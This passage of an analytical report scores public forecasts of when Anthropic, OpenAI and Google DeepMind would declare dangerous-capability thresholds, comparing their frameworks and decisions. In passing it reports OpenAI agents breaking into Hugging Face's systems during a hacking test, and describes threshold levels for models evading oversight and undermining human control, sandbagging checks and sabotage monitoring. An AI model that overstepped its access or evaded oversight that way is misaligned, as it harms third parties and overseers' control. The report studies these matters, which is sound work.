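| Developing high-value cyberattacks without human help | 15% |
| None known by the start of 2030 | 15% |
| Enabling a new kind of CBRN attack | 7% |
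| Carrying out a cyberattack from a detailed plan | 4% |

These prices can't be compared directly with the 40% on Metaculus, because the market was about which threshold would come first, not when. A trader who was certain that AI would soon help undergraduates make weapons could still have given that answer a low price if they expected automated machine learning work to arrive sooner. Even so, traders didn't strongly expect biology to be first. Splitting the 85% for "some threshold" evenly among the six answers would give each about 14%, and the undergraduate answer was only three points higher.

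If OpenAI's designations settled the question, the undergraduate answer would have won, since the company applied the High label in biology well before it did so in cybersecurity. But Mowshowitz promised to choose a winner only when he was at least 90% confident that a model had met a condition, and OpenAI's statement that it lacks definitive evidence falls well short of that. He had accepted a precaution as sufficient proof of danger in the ASL-3 market, but the rule there was his best judgement, with no 90% threshold.

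Traders had spotted problems with the undergraduate answer early on. One pointed out that an uncensored model could already explain how to make sulphur mustard, an old chemical weapon. The reply, evidently from Mowshowitz, was that this "presumably" wouldn't count, and that he would interpret the phrase as Anthropic meant it. (The wording is in fact OpenAI's.) Others asked whether the model had to supply knowledge, which students can often find themselves, or help with the harder task of getting materials and equipment.

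The Manifold market was still open on 19 April 2026, with the same 47 traders and the same seven prices as in July 2025, so the designation had not changed the prices. Someone who expected Mowshowitz to accept the designation could have bought the undergraduate answer at 0.17 for a possible payout of 1, but might have had to wait until 2030 to receive it.

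## Forecasts of Google DeepMind reaching a critical capability level

In 2025, Google DeepMind published dangerous-capability results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model set off an alert in at least one area, but the company did not report that any of them had reached a critical capability level (CCL). Three forecasting questions about Google covered only CCLs, and each had at most four forecasters.

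Google DeepMind took a precautionary step like Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but CCLs alone do not show it. On 1 August, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, Google released Deep Think with extra safeguards against weapons misuse because it could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL. Google had no name for this step, which made it easy to miss and hard to write a question about.

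### What Google disclosed, model by model

| Model and date of results | Area | Main result | Alert threshold | CCL | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | Cyber | 4 of 12 hard challenges solved | Reached | Not reached | More frequent tests, faster work on safeguards |
| | CBRN | Detailed knowledge, but gaps at key steps | Not reached | Not reached | None specific to the result |
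| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | CBRN | Substantial help with some stages of an attack | Reached | Undecided | Filters, monitoring, account bans, safety case |
| | Cyber | 4 of 12 hard challenges solved | Reached | Not reached | Safeguards in place, more frequent tests |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Cyber | 11 of 12 older hard challenges, 0 of 13 new ones | Reached | Not reached | Safeguards continued |
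| | CBRN | Accurate answers with too little detail or novelty | Not reached | Not reached | Safeguards continued as a precaution |

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a model card, the document in which it reports a model's tests and limitations. According to Fortune (2025), critics said this broke commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 16 April, described a report on dangerous capabilities as "coming soon". Google had added the results by the card's 9 May update. A question about when Google will first *report* that a model has reached a critical capability level can therefore resolve weeks after the public gets the model.

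The cyber tests were "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a simulated server and retrieve hidden information. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved a third of the challenges that Google rated as hard for an experienced professional. This triggered an alert for "Cyber Uplift 1", the critical capability level at which a model would cut the cost of a high-impact attack to a tenth or less, compared with using the AI tools of 2024. Google thought a revision "in the next few months" might reach that level.

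When a model stays below an alert threshold, Google also assumes that no model developed before the next scheduled tests will reach the CCL. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed below the alert threshold for weapons, and Google was confident that its models were unlikely to reach that CCL before the next regular tests. Twelve weeks later, it was no longer sure that Deep Think was below the CCL. Google had tested Deep Think because its framework also calls for tests whenever a model is exceptionally better than the last one.

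### Deep Think and the precaution

Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several hypotheses in parallel. For Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), eight internal and seven external experts worked through specific attack scenarios, asking what an attacker with few resources would need at each stage. They estimated how much the model would raise the attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They expected the model to provide substantial help beyond web searches in some parts of the process. Their assessment and the model's general capabilities were the main reasons for the alert.

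This is weaker evidence than a trial in which people use the model, and the card gives no figures for the experts' estimates. In interim results from independent testers, the model sometimes gave specific, usable technical help, but it also made errors that only an expert would notice, a serious drawback for a non-expert attacker. Google concluded that it needed "more detailed study" to decide whether the model had reached the CCL.

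In the meantime, it released the model with these protections:

- Filters and training to stop the model from giving dangerous answers, together with limits on how much anyone can use it.
- An automated system that reviews usage after the fact and passes suspicious cases to human reviewers, including weapons experts.
- Restrictions or bans for accounts that seriously misuse the model.
- Continual attempts by Google's own testers to get around the safeguards.

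The version of Google DeepMind's framework in force at the time required a "safety case", a structured argument that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, for any model that reached a misuse CCL. A governance body had to approve the safety case before general release. Google wrote one for Deep Think, and its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed it before the launch. Google also said its protection of the model's weights already met the level recommended for the weapons CCL. It therefore took roughly the same steps for Deep Think as it would have had to take if the model had reached the CCL.

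Google gave no success rates for the filters or the monitoring, so outsiders can't tell whether its safeguards were as strong as Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

### The verdict on Deep Think and the results for Gemini 3 Pro

Google took less than four months to resolve whether Deep Think had reached the critical capability level (CCL). In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November, the company wrote that further analysis had "confirmed that the CCL was not met". Google seems to be the only one of the three companies to have published a finding on whether the model that prompted its precaution had reached the relevant threshold.

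Google kept its weapons safeguards anyway and also applied them to Gemini 3 Pro, even though that model didn't reach the alert threshold for weapons.

Deep Think had set off the alert and Gemini 3 Pro did not, even though Gemini 3 Pro did better on a set of biology benchmarks and about equally well on a test of virology troubleshooting. One reason is that Google had reworded the weapons CCL in September. The new version concerned extra expected harm, and Google considered it better calibrated to the real world.

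The evidence had changed too. Experts who tested Gemini 3 Pro found that it mostly saved time by summarising public information. Outside testers thought it could even hinder people with less technical training. Google also considered preliminary results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did physical laboratory work using either AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or only the internet. Such a trial resembles the real danger more closely than Anthropic's written plans or OpenAI's quizzes. Google published no numbers from it, but listed an external uplift trial among the evidence that didn't show severe additional harm. It is unclear whether Gemini 3 Pro would have triggered an alert under the old wording.

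In cybersecurity, Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of the 12 older hard challenges, with 75 attempts at each. Google estimated that the Gemini 2.5 models could solve 6, up from the 4 it had reported earlier, probably because it now allowed more attempts. It had given Gemini 2.5 Pro 50 attempts at each challenge in the summer and 100 by November. Google counts a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, so a model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a 64% chance of solving a challenge in 50 attempts and an 87% chance in 100.

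The older challenges each tested one step of an attack. Google had expected them to become too easy for models and had commissioned 13 new ones that simulate whole attacks. Gemini 3 Pro could not complete any of the new challenges, which is Google's main evidence that the model was still below the CCL. In May, Google had thought a model might reach that CCL within months, but none had by November.

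### The forecasts

| Question | People | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Google reports CBRN uplift level 1 | 1 | Later than June 2036 |
| Google reports instrumental reasoning level 1 | 1 | 1 June 2026 |
| Google reports instrumental reasoning level 2 | 1 | 13 August 2027 |
| Google reports that AI can automate AI research, by the end of 2025 | 3, later 4 | 16%, later 11% |
| The same, by the end of June 2026 | 3, later 4 | 24% |

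The first question, Metaculus' *When will Google first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025), opened on 25 June 2025, five weeks before Google published the Deep Think card. Only one person made a forecast, and their estimate falls after the question's closing date of 1 January 2036. Taken literally, it means Google would more likely than not go more than ten years without reporting that a system had reached the weapons CCL.

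That date looks far too late as a forecast of what AI will be able to do, but it is easier to defend as a forecast of what Google will *report*. Google can raise an alert, add safeguards and later conclude that the model was below the critical capability level, and it did all of this within the next five months. A forecaster who had thought carefully about the reporting rules might have chosen a very late date for that reason, but this is a single answer with no explanation, and it is just as likely to have been careless.

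Instrumental reasoning, in Google's framework, is a model's ability to understand its own situation and get around oversight. A model reaches level 1 if these skills are good enough that, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". It reaches level 2 if this is true even when people monitor its outputs, including its written reasoning. Because the definition includes Google's uncertainty, a statement that the company couldn't rule out this danger would mean that a model had reached the level, whereas saying the same about weapons left open whether a model had reached that CCL.

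The dates in Metaculus' *When will Google first report that an AI system has reached or* (2025) are probably rough guesses. The date for level 2 is only three days before a lone forecaster's date for OpenAI reaching Critical in biology, on a Metaculus question that opened the same day. Google's 2025 tests gave little support for an early date. Deep Think solved 3 of 11 challenges on situational awareness and 1 of 4 on stealth, and Gemini 3 Pro's scores were the same. In some transcripts, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that it was in an artificial environment, but Google found no case of it deliberately doing badly on a test.

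Manifold's *When will a Google AI system achieve an "Autonomy level 1"* copied a Metaculus question about a model that could "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline at a competitive cost". The earlier of two undated copies of the market page shows three traders and a 16% chance that Google would report such a model before 2026. The later copy shows four traders, 50 more mana in volume and an 11% chance. The chance may have fallen only because less of the year remained.

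No other price in the market had moved. The chance was 45% by the middle of 2027 and 55% by the end of that year, so the median fell in the second half of 2027. The price for the middle of 2028 was also 55%, which implies no chance of the event happening in the first half of 2028. That is implausible, but the market had only four traders, and none of them had corrected it.

The low price for 2025 was reasonable. Google measured progress with research tasks that take a human several hours, where a score of 1 matches a careful human solution. Deep Think averaged 0.96, but Google noted that the tasks were simpler than real research and that the model still trailed humans overall. Gemini 3 Pro was about twice as good as the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks, but its total score remained well below even the alert threshold.

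None of these questions is a forecast of Google's first alert. Both Metaculus questions opened after the alert was public. The Manifold market's description refers to "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)", a name Google added to its model card on 9 May, when the card already contained the cyber results. None of the three questions concerns cyber uplift, the only area in which Google had raised an alert when the Metaculus questions opened.

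### One test result under three frameworks

If all three companies' models had gotten the same weapons test results as Deep Think in the summer of 2025, nobody could have said for sure whether the models were above the threshold. Experts would have found that they substantially helped with some stages of an attack, while other testers would have found serious gaps.

| Company | What it has to decide | Decision on this result | What the public sees |
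|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Can it show that the model is far enough below the threshold? | No, so it treats the threshold as passed | ASL-3 safeguards activated |
| OpenAI | Is the model High, or should the company treat it as High? | Treat it as High | A High designation |
| Google DeepMind | Has the model reached the alert threshold, and has it reached the CCL? | Alert reached, CCL undecided | An alert and "more evaluation needed" |

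All three companies would add safeguards to equally dangerous models, but their labels differ because Anthropic's describes safeguards, while OpenAI's and Google's describe capability. OpenAI was willing to apply its label without finding that a model had reached the capability, but Google reports a critical capability level (CCL) as reached only if it has made that finding. Google also had no label for the extra safeguards, so it had no named set of safeguards to announce as "activated".

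The comparison isn't exact, because Google's CCL at the time required a substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds did not mention. An attacker with few resources is also not necessarily a novice, since a trained biologist could lack money and equipment. The same result might therefore be further from Google's threshold than from the other two. But Google's baseline of no generative AI was close to OpenAI's, because little of the generative AI available in 2021 could have helped an attacker. Google also said it "cannot rule out" that Deep Think had reached the CCL, which is almost the same as Anthropic's wording on Claude Opus 4. The differences between the thresholds are therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference in labels.

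The question "Will Google add safeguards because a model may have reached the weapons CCL?" would have resolved YES on 1 August 2025, but "Will Google report that a model has reached the weapons CCL in 2025?" would have resolved NO. In cybersecurity, too, Google had safeguards in place by August for a CCL that none of its 2025 models reached.

Questions about the precautionary step have since become easier to write. In the November report, Google explained that it designates a model as "cannot rule out being at the CCL" if the evidence leaves that possibility open, and then adds safeguards. A question writer could ask whether Google will use this designation for a model by a given date.

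### What Google has changed and reported since

Google introduced version 3.0 of the framework on 22 September 2025. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained that the new version sharpened the CCLs to identify the threats that most need strict governance. Google continued to apply safeguards before models reached a CCL, as part of its normal development process, so CCLs had become an even poorer guide to when safeguards would arrive. Version 3.0 also added a CCL for harmful manipulation and renamed the level for automating AI research. "Automation level 1" now meant doing the work of any team at Google that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. Automating one team's work may be easier than automating the whole research process, so the Manifold market could resolve differently under its old wording than under Google's new wording.

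Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April 2026, introduced "tracked capability levels", or TCLs. They lie below the CCLs and cover harm that would be significant but not severe. There are two:

- **CBRN.** The model helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that cause significant but not severe harm.
- **Stealth and situational awareness.** The model understands its situation and can evade oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control, absent further safeguards.

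Google has to assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable before releasing a model that has reached a TCL. A model at a CCL also needs a safety case. The weapons TCL is another reason forecasters could be wrong, because a question about the CCL would still resolve NO if Google reported a material risk of its model helping someone carry out a chemical or biological attack.

The second TCL makes the Metaculus question on instrumental reasoning harder to resolve. The TCL's wording is almost identical to that of the old level 1, and version 3.1 has no counterpart to level 2. If a model reached the new TCL, a resolver who read the question literally could say that the old level no longer exists, while one who cared about the capability would probably accept the TCL. The forecast date of 1 June 2026 came six weeks after the change.

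Under the new version, an alert also seems to indicate that a model is closer to a CCL than an alert did in 2025. In its May 2025 card, Google wrote that it set its alert thresholds "significantly below" the CCLs, but in its 2026 glossary it describes them as "marginally earlier". The company can also change an alert threshold if a model reaches it while still far from the CCL. Estimates of the chance of reaching a CCL that rely on past alerts therefore need to account for which version of the framework was in force.

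Google can also consider competitors when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. If another company already offers a similarly capable model with few protections, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk and accept weaker safeguards.

ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an annotated version of Google's document, quotes Google as saying that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro. The model again reached the alert threshold but not the critical capability level, and Google kept its safeguards in place.

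On 30 September, Riley (2026) reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that Google had given its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, to cybersecurity defenders first. A company might well do this if it thought a model was close to or past the cyber CCL, but releasing a model in stages is not the same as reporting that it has reached a CCL.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, is clearer on AI research. Its first finding is that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and its second is that AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved. Both findings are hard to reconcile with a model that can fully automate AI research, so the traders who gave this only a 24% chance by the middle of 2026 were right to think it unlikely.

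## Forecasts of the levels above: ASL-4 and its counterparts

In January 2025, Manifold traders gave a 6% chance that Anthropic would announce an ASL-4 system by the end of the year, and it did not. Forecasts made after the 2025 activations have been less accurate. Most put the next levels in late 2027 or 2028, but OpenAI and Anthropic each reported passing a higher threshold in the autumn of 2026. By then Anthropic had also rewritten the thresholds that the forecasts were about.

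### An ASL-4 announcement in 2025

The ASL-4 market on Manifold had the same strict wording as cash's market on ASL-3. It would resolve NO on 1 January 2026 unless Anthropic made an unhedged announcement. The price was 6% on 10 January, when nine people had traded 286 mana. It was 8% in May and 7% in July. Every model Anthropic released in 2025 ran under ASL-2 or ASL-3, so the answer under the written terms is NO.

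On the same January day, the ASL-3 market stood at 65%, so traders distinguished between the two levels. The ASL-4 question was easy to forecast, though. The ASL-4 market's description quotes Anthropic's 2023 policy, which left the level undefined because it was "too far from present systems". Even without seeing any test results, a trader could have guessed that Anthropic wouldn't define the level, build a model that needed it and announce it all within twelve months. Traders had been about as confident of a NO near the end of Mowshowitz's 2024 market on ASL-3, which stood at 4% a month before it resolved NO.

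The price hardly moved between January and July, although Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May. The lack of movement was reasonable, because the company had ruled out ASL-4 for Claude Opus 4. But at a price this low, it is hard to tell whether traders believed the probability was 6%, 3% or 1%. Someone who bought NO at 0.94 in January could earn only about 6% by tying up their mana for a year, so traders had little incentive to correct a small error.

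### Forecasts made after the activations

In the summer of 2025, a group on Metaculus called the Risk Threshold Forecasting community published questions about the next thresholds, and Manifold soon had copies of some of them. The main ones concerned these levels:

- **CBRN-4.** The model substantially helps a moderately resourced state programme, with its own experts, to develop weapons, for example by designing new ones.
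- **AI R&D-4.** The model can fully take over the job of a junior researcher who works remotely for Anthropic.
- **AI R&D-5.** The model can dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", roughly the pace at which AI systems improve.
- **OpenAI's High level in self-improvement.** The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

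Anthropic had added CBRN-4, and split its AI research threshold into two levels, only in March 2025.

Three forecasters on Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) expected the first report for CBRN-4 on 16 October 2027. Two forecasters on Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025) expected the first report for AI R&D-4 on 14 August 2027 and for AI R&D-5 on 22 February 2028.

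The two Manifold markets give probabilities for a series of deadlines. *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4* had five traders in a copy from December 2025, and *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level* had three in a copy from September. The first answer in each is "Before H1 2026", meaning before 2026 begins.

| Reached by | Anthropic, ASL-4 | OpenAI, High in self-improvement |
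|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 6% | 16% |
| Middle of 2026 | 12% | 20% |
| End of 2026 | 20% | 31% |
| Middle of 2027 | 35% | 43% |
| End of 2027 | 50% | 46% |
| Middle of 2028 | 48% | 59% |
| End of 2028 | 52% | 63% |
| Middle of 2030 | 63% | 72% |

The ASL-4 prices can't all be right, because the price for mid-2028 is lower than the price for the end of 2027, and any level reached by the earlier date would also have been reached by the later one. The 6% for 2025 also looks out of date, since the copy is from December, when at most a few weeks of the year were left. These are the guesses of a handful of people, some of whom may have answered on both sites.

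Still, the forecasts are fairly consistent. The ASL-4 market implied a 50% chance by the end of 2027, two months after the Metaculus date for CBRN-4. The median date for OpenAI was in the first half of 2028.

The wording of these questions reflects lessons from May 2025. The ASL-4 market's description makes clear that the ASL-3 activation was a precaution. The Metaculus questions name particular thresholds and require a report from Anthropic, which is clearer than asking when a model will "be ASL-4". But the more closely a question follows a company's wording, the more easily the company can make it unworkable by editing a document, as Anthropic did within eight months.

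### Anthropic's rewritten policy

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out and that doing so took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". If a model did cross the threshold, the policy would require an affirmative case, a written argument identifying the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them.

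Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. As in the ASL-3 decision, Anthropic did something close to what a threshold required without finding that the model had crossed it. A forecaster waiting for a report that a system had reached AI R&D-4 would therefore not have counted this one.

Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes the old policy as a set of capability levels with required protections, backed by a commitment to pause. In the new version, Anthropic moved the capability thresholds into a table of recommendations for the whole industry. It lists its own plans separately, and says of the more demanding recommendations that "we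 cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports that cover all its deployed models. It has kept the ASL-3 protections, but for models that cross a higher threshold it has a list of plans, not a package of safeguards called ASL-4 to activate. Forecasts of when Anthropic will "reach ASL-4" therefore concern an event that the company has no particular reason to announce.

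The thresholds also changed. CB-1 is the tier for known weapons, and CB-2 is the tier above it. Neither name includes nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic clarified its AI research threshold in April 2026 and revised the one for novel chemical and biological weapons in May, so even a forecast made in March 2026 could be about outdated wording.

### The AI research threshold in November 2026

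*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways Anthropic can meet the new AI research threshold. The first is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the pace of AI progress to double. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely. This second condition is also met if Anthropic expects the doubling but has not yet observed it.

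On 2 November 2026, in the prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Eight days later it amended the document to say that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before the amendment, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, had said that Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

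In 2025, Anthropic applied the safeguards to Opus 4 without settling the finding. In November 2026, it made the finding first and told investors it was still "evaluating the implications". Its plans for this stage include recording all critical AI development work and using AI to watch staff and AI systems for signs of sabotage or theft.

The evidence for the finding is hard to check. In an August report, Anthropic had estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR saw a private version of the report and calculated from Anthropic's figures that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although according to Zinner most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Anthropic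 redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The unpublished material included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence on which Anthropic based its finding a few days later.

OpenAI sets a much higher bar for its top level. A model is Critical in self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. A doubling, as in Anthropic's finding, would fall well short of that.

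### Late forecasts and broken questions

| Forecast from 2025 | Median | Events by December 2026 | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI R&D-4 | August 2027 | Anthropic dropped the threshold without reporting it crossed | Cannot resolve as written |
| AI R&D-5 | February 2028 | Anthropic reported meeting a similar threshold | Looks late, but the wording doesn't fit |
| CBRN-4 | October 2027 | CB-2 took its place, not reached | Not late, but needs a generous reading |
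| ASL-4 | End of 2027 | No safeguard level of that name to activate | Cannot resolve as written |
| OpenAI, High in self-improvement | First half of 2028 | OpenAI's Astra announcements named a level only for cybersecurity | Still resolvable |

The date for AI R&D-5 is the clearest miss. In version 3.0, Anthropic described its new threshold as compressing two years of AI progress into one, which is a natural reading of "dramatic acceleration". If the November finding counts, the forecast date was 15 months too late. The two forecasters also expected AI R&D-4 to come about six months before AI R&D-5, but Anthropic reported the faster pace without ever reporting a model that could replace an entry-level researcher.

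However, the finding probably doesn't count under the Metaculus wording, which requires Anthropic to report that "an AI system" has reached the level. Anthropic described its own rate of progress and named no model. Few question writers in 2025 would have thought to allow for a developer crossing a capability threshold without its newest model crossing it.

Defining the event now takes a lot of work, as a forecast from November 2026 shows. In FutureSearch's *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination*, an AI forecasting system gave a 78% chance of such a determination before 21 May 2027. Anthropic would have to state that a model had crossed one of three thresholds (CB-2, the second tier for cyberattacks, or the AI research threshold) or activate equivalent safeguards. The system did not count the November finding because it concerned the company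 rather than a model.

Most of the 78% probability comes from the safeguards route. Anthropic's roadmap gives 1 January 2027 as the target date for comprehensive monitoring of its internal work, and its next Risk Report is due around February. The capability routes look less likely because Mythos 5.2 still makes errors of scientific judgement that keep it below CB-2, and it cannot mount novel cyberattacks on its own. The forecast seems somewhat high because Anthropic could introduce the monitoring as a routine update without calling it an activation, a risk FutureSearch acknowledges.

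OpenAI's High designations in 2025 were in biology and chemistry. The market had given a 16% chance of one in self-improvement that year, but none was made. The market's later dates depend on designations that OpenAI makes for each model, under category names that have not changed so far.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI did pass a higher threshold in 2026, in cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

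This began as a precaution, like those of 2025, but on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the threshold. In tests led by experts, Astra had broken out of a web browser's protective sandbox and run commands on the underlying computer. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control. In a separate test on 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, it had found and exploited two others that nobody had reported.

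OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a finding on cybersecurity, while its biology assessment remained unresolved throughout the second half of 2025. This is probably because a working attack on a real browser directly demonstrates the dangerous ability, whereas no developer can safely test whether a novice would succeed in making a biological weapon.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). It initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. The release came only seven months after OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. The one Metaculus forecaster in July 2025 had expected a gap of sixteen months between High and Critical in biology.

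### Pausing a model

The early safety frameworks were partly promises to stop if a model became too dangerous. In September 2023, *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) asked Metaculus forecasters whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 "because they detect dangerous capabilities". The question drew 52 forecasters and resolved No for all three companies in January 2025. In the autumn of 2025, the Metaculus forecast gave a 0.1% chance that, before 2026, any of the three would announce a pause on all training runs above a certain size.

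A company could activate higher safeguards without pausing, so anyone who treated a pause as the natural sign that a framework was working would have missed the steps the companies took in 2025.

Pauses did follow in 2026, though the old question was poorly suited to them. OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks in response to an incident rather than a capability test. During a hacking test, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also held back certain larger training runs until 28 August.

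The pause OpenAI announced on 7 August fits the question better. Because of what Astra might be able to do, OpenAI suspended internal work on the model that didn't yet meet its stricter security rules. A strict resolver could still object that OpenAI had not yet detected a Critical capability and had only failed to rule one out. Traders raised the same objection over ASL-3.

Anthropic's pause came on 30 November. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers will hold it back "when something looks wrong". Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. That is a broader reason than a dangerous result in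 one model, and a pause on general release doesn't necessarily stop a company from training models or using them internally.

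## How accurate the forecasts were and what the forecasters misjudged

The AI 2025 survey had the largest crowd and the least accurate forecast of those with a clear outcome. Its median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would report a High CBRN score by the end of 2025, and the organisers resolved that question yes. Manifold traders did better on ASL-3, putting the probability at 53% in January 2025 and 81% five days before the release. These results are too few to rank the crowds, but they can help test why the 30% was so low. Survey respondents probably underestimated how easily a developer could be unable to rule out that a model had reached a threshold, more than they underestimated how dangerous the models would be.

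### The scores

The table shows the number of days from each forecast to the developer's announcement if the event happened, or to the question's deadline if it didn't. Where the outcome is unclear, it shows the number of days to the precautionary step and gives both possible scores.

| Question | Date of forecast | People | Forecast | Outcome | Days ahead | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
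| Manifold, ASL-3 model released by end of 2024 | 30 Nov 2024 | 74 | 4% | NO | 31 | 0.00 |
| Manifold, ASL-3 model released by end of 2025 | 31 Jan 2025 | 49 | 53% | YES | 111 | 0.22 |
| Manifold, the same | 17 May 2025 | 53 | 81% | YES | 5 | 0.04 |
| Manifold, unhedged ASL-3 announcement in 2025 | 12 Apr 2025 | 27 | 72% | Unclear | 40 | 0.08 if YES, 0.52 if NO |
| Manifold, misuse before autonomy as the cause of ASL-3 | Apr 2025 | 21 or fewer | 67% | Probably YES | About 220 | 0.11 |
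| Manifold, ASL-4 announcement in 2025 | 31 Jan 2025 | 9 | 6% | NO | 334 | 0.00 |
| Survey, OpenAI Medium in cybersecurity | By 20 Jan 2025 | 300 to 350 | 60% | YES | 36 | 0.16 |
| Survey, OpenAI Medium in autonomy | By 20 Jan 2025 | 300 to 350 | 65% | YES | 11 | 0.12 |
| Survey, OpenAI High in CBRN | By 20 Jan 2025 | 300 to 350 | 30% | YES | 178 | 0.49 |
| Survey, OpenAI High in persuasion | By 20 Jan 2025 | 300 to 350 | 40% | Void | | None |
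| Harvard group, OpenAI High in CBRN | Mid-Feb 2025 | 10 | 65% | Unclear | About 150 | 0.12 if YES, 0.42 if NO |
| Metaculus, OpenAI High in CBRN | 8 Jul 2025 | 9 | 40% | Unresolved | 9 | 0.36 if YES, 0.16 if NO |
| Manifold, OpenAI High in self-improvement in 2025 | Sep 2025 | 3 | 16% | NO | About 100 | 0.03 |
| Manifold, Google reports automated AI research in 2025 | Undated | 3 | 16% | NO | Unknown | 0.03 |

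The January price on ASL-3 had a squared error of (0.53 − 1)² = 0.22. By May, the error had fallen to (0.81 − 1)² = 0.04. The forecast on the survey's CBRN question had a squared error of (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49.

Eight questions have a clear outcome, and their average score is about 0.13, using the January price for ASL-3. That average is less impressive than it sounds because four of the eight asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who had answered 10% to all four without reading them would have scored 0.01 on each, about as well as the traders did.

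The survey's three resolved risk questions are a harder test, and the forecasts on them average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. This result depends heavily on how the organisers resolved the two High questions, and either of two other decisions would have brought the average below 0.25. If they had voided the CBRN question, as they planned to in May 2025, the remaining two would average 0.14. If they had instead scored persuasion as a no, because OpenAI never reported a High score for it, the average over four questions would be 0.23.

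### What so few questions can show

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. The survey had only one resolved question with a 30% median, and a single outcome can't show whether that forecast was well calibrated.

If the survey's medians of 60%, 30% and 65% had been exactly right, and the three outcomes had been independent, the respondents should have expected an average score of 0.23. They would still have scored 0.26 or worse about 40% of the time through bad luck, so a score of 0.26 is only weak evidence about their forecasting skill.

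The three outcomes weren't independent, because they all depended on OpenAI's models, tests and reporting rules. The forecasts were linked too. Binksmith and colleagues found that people who gave high answers on one of the survey's questions tended to give high answers on most others. If respondents shared a mistaken view of OpenAI, it would have affected all three forecasts.

The evidence on the same crowd's calibration is slightly better for other subjects. Respondents could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. According to Epoch AI, the share of ranges that contained it averaged 77% over seven questions, close to 80%, and varied from 58% for AI companies' revenue to 87% for a programming benchmark. But the 906 ranges were checked against only seven true values, one per question, and only about a third of those who answered gave a range.

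### Three steps to a yes

For a question about higher safeguards to resolve yes, three things have to happen. The developer must test a strong enough model in time, it must be unable to rule the threshold out, and it must announce this in a form that the question counts. The probability of a yes is the product of the three:

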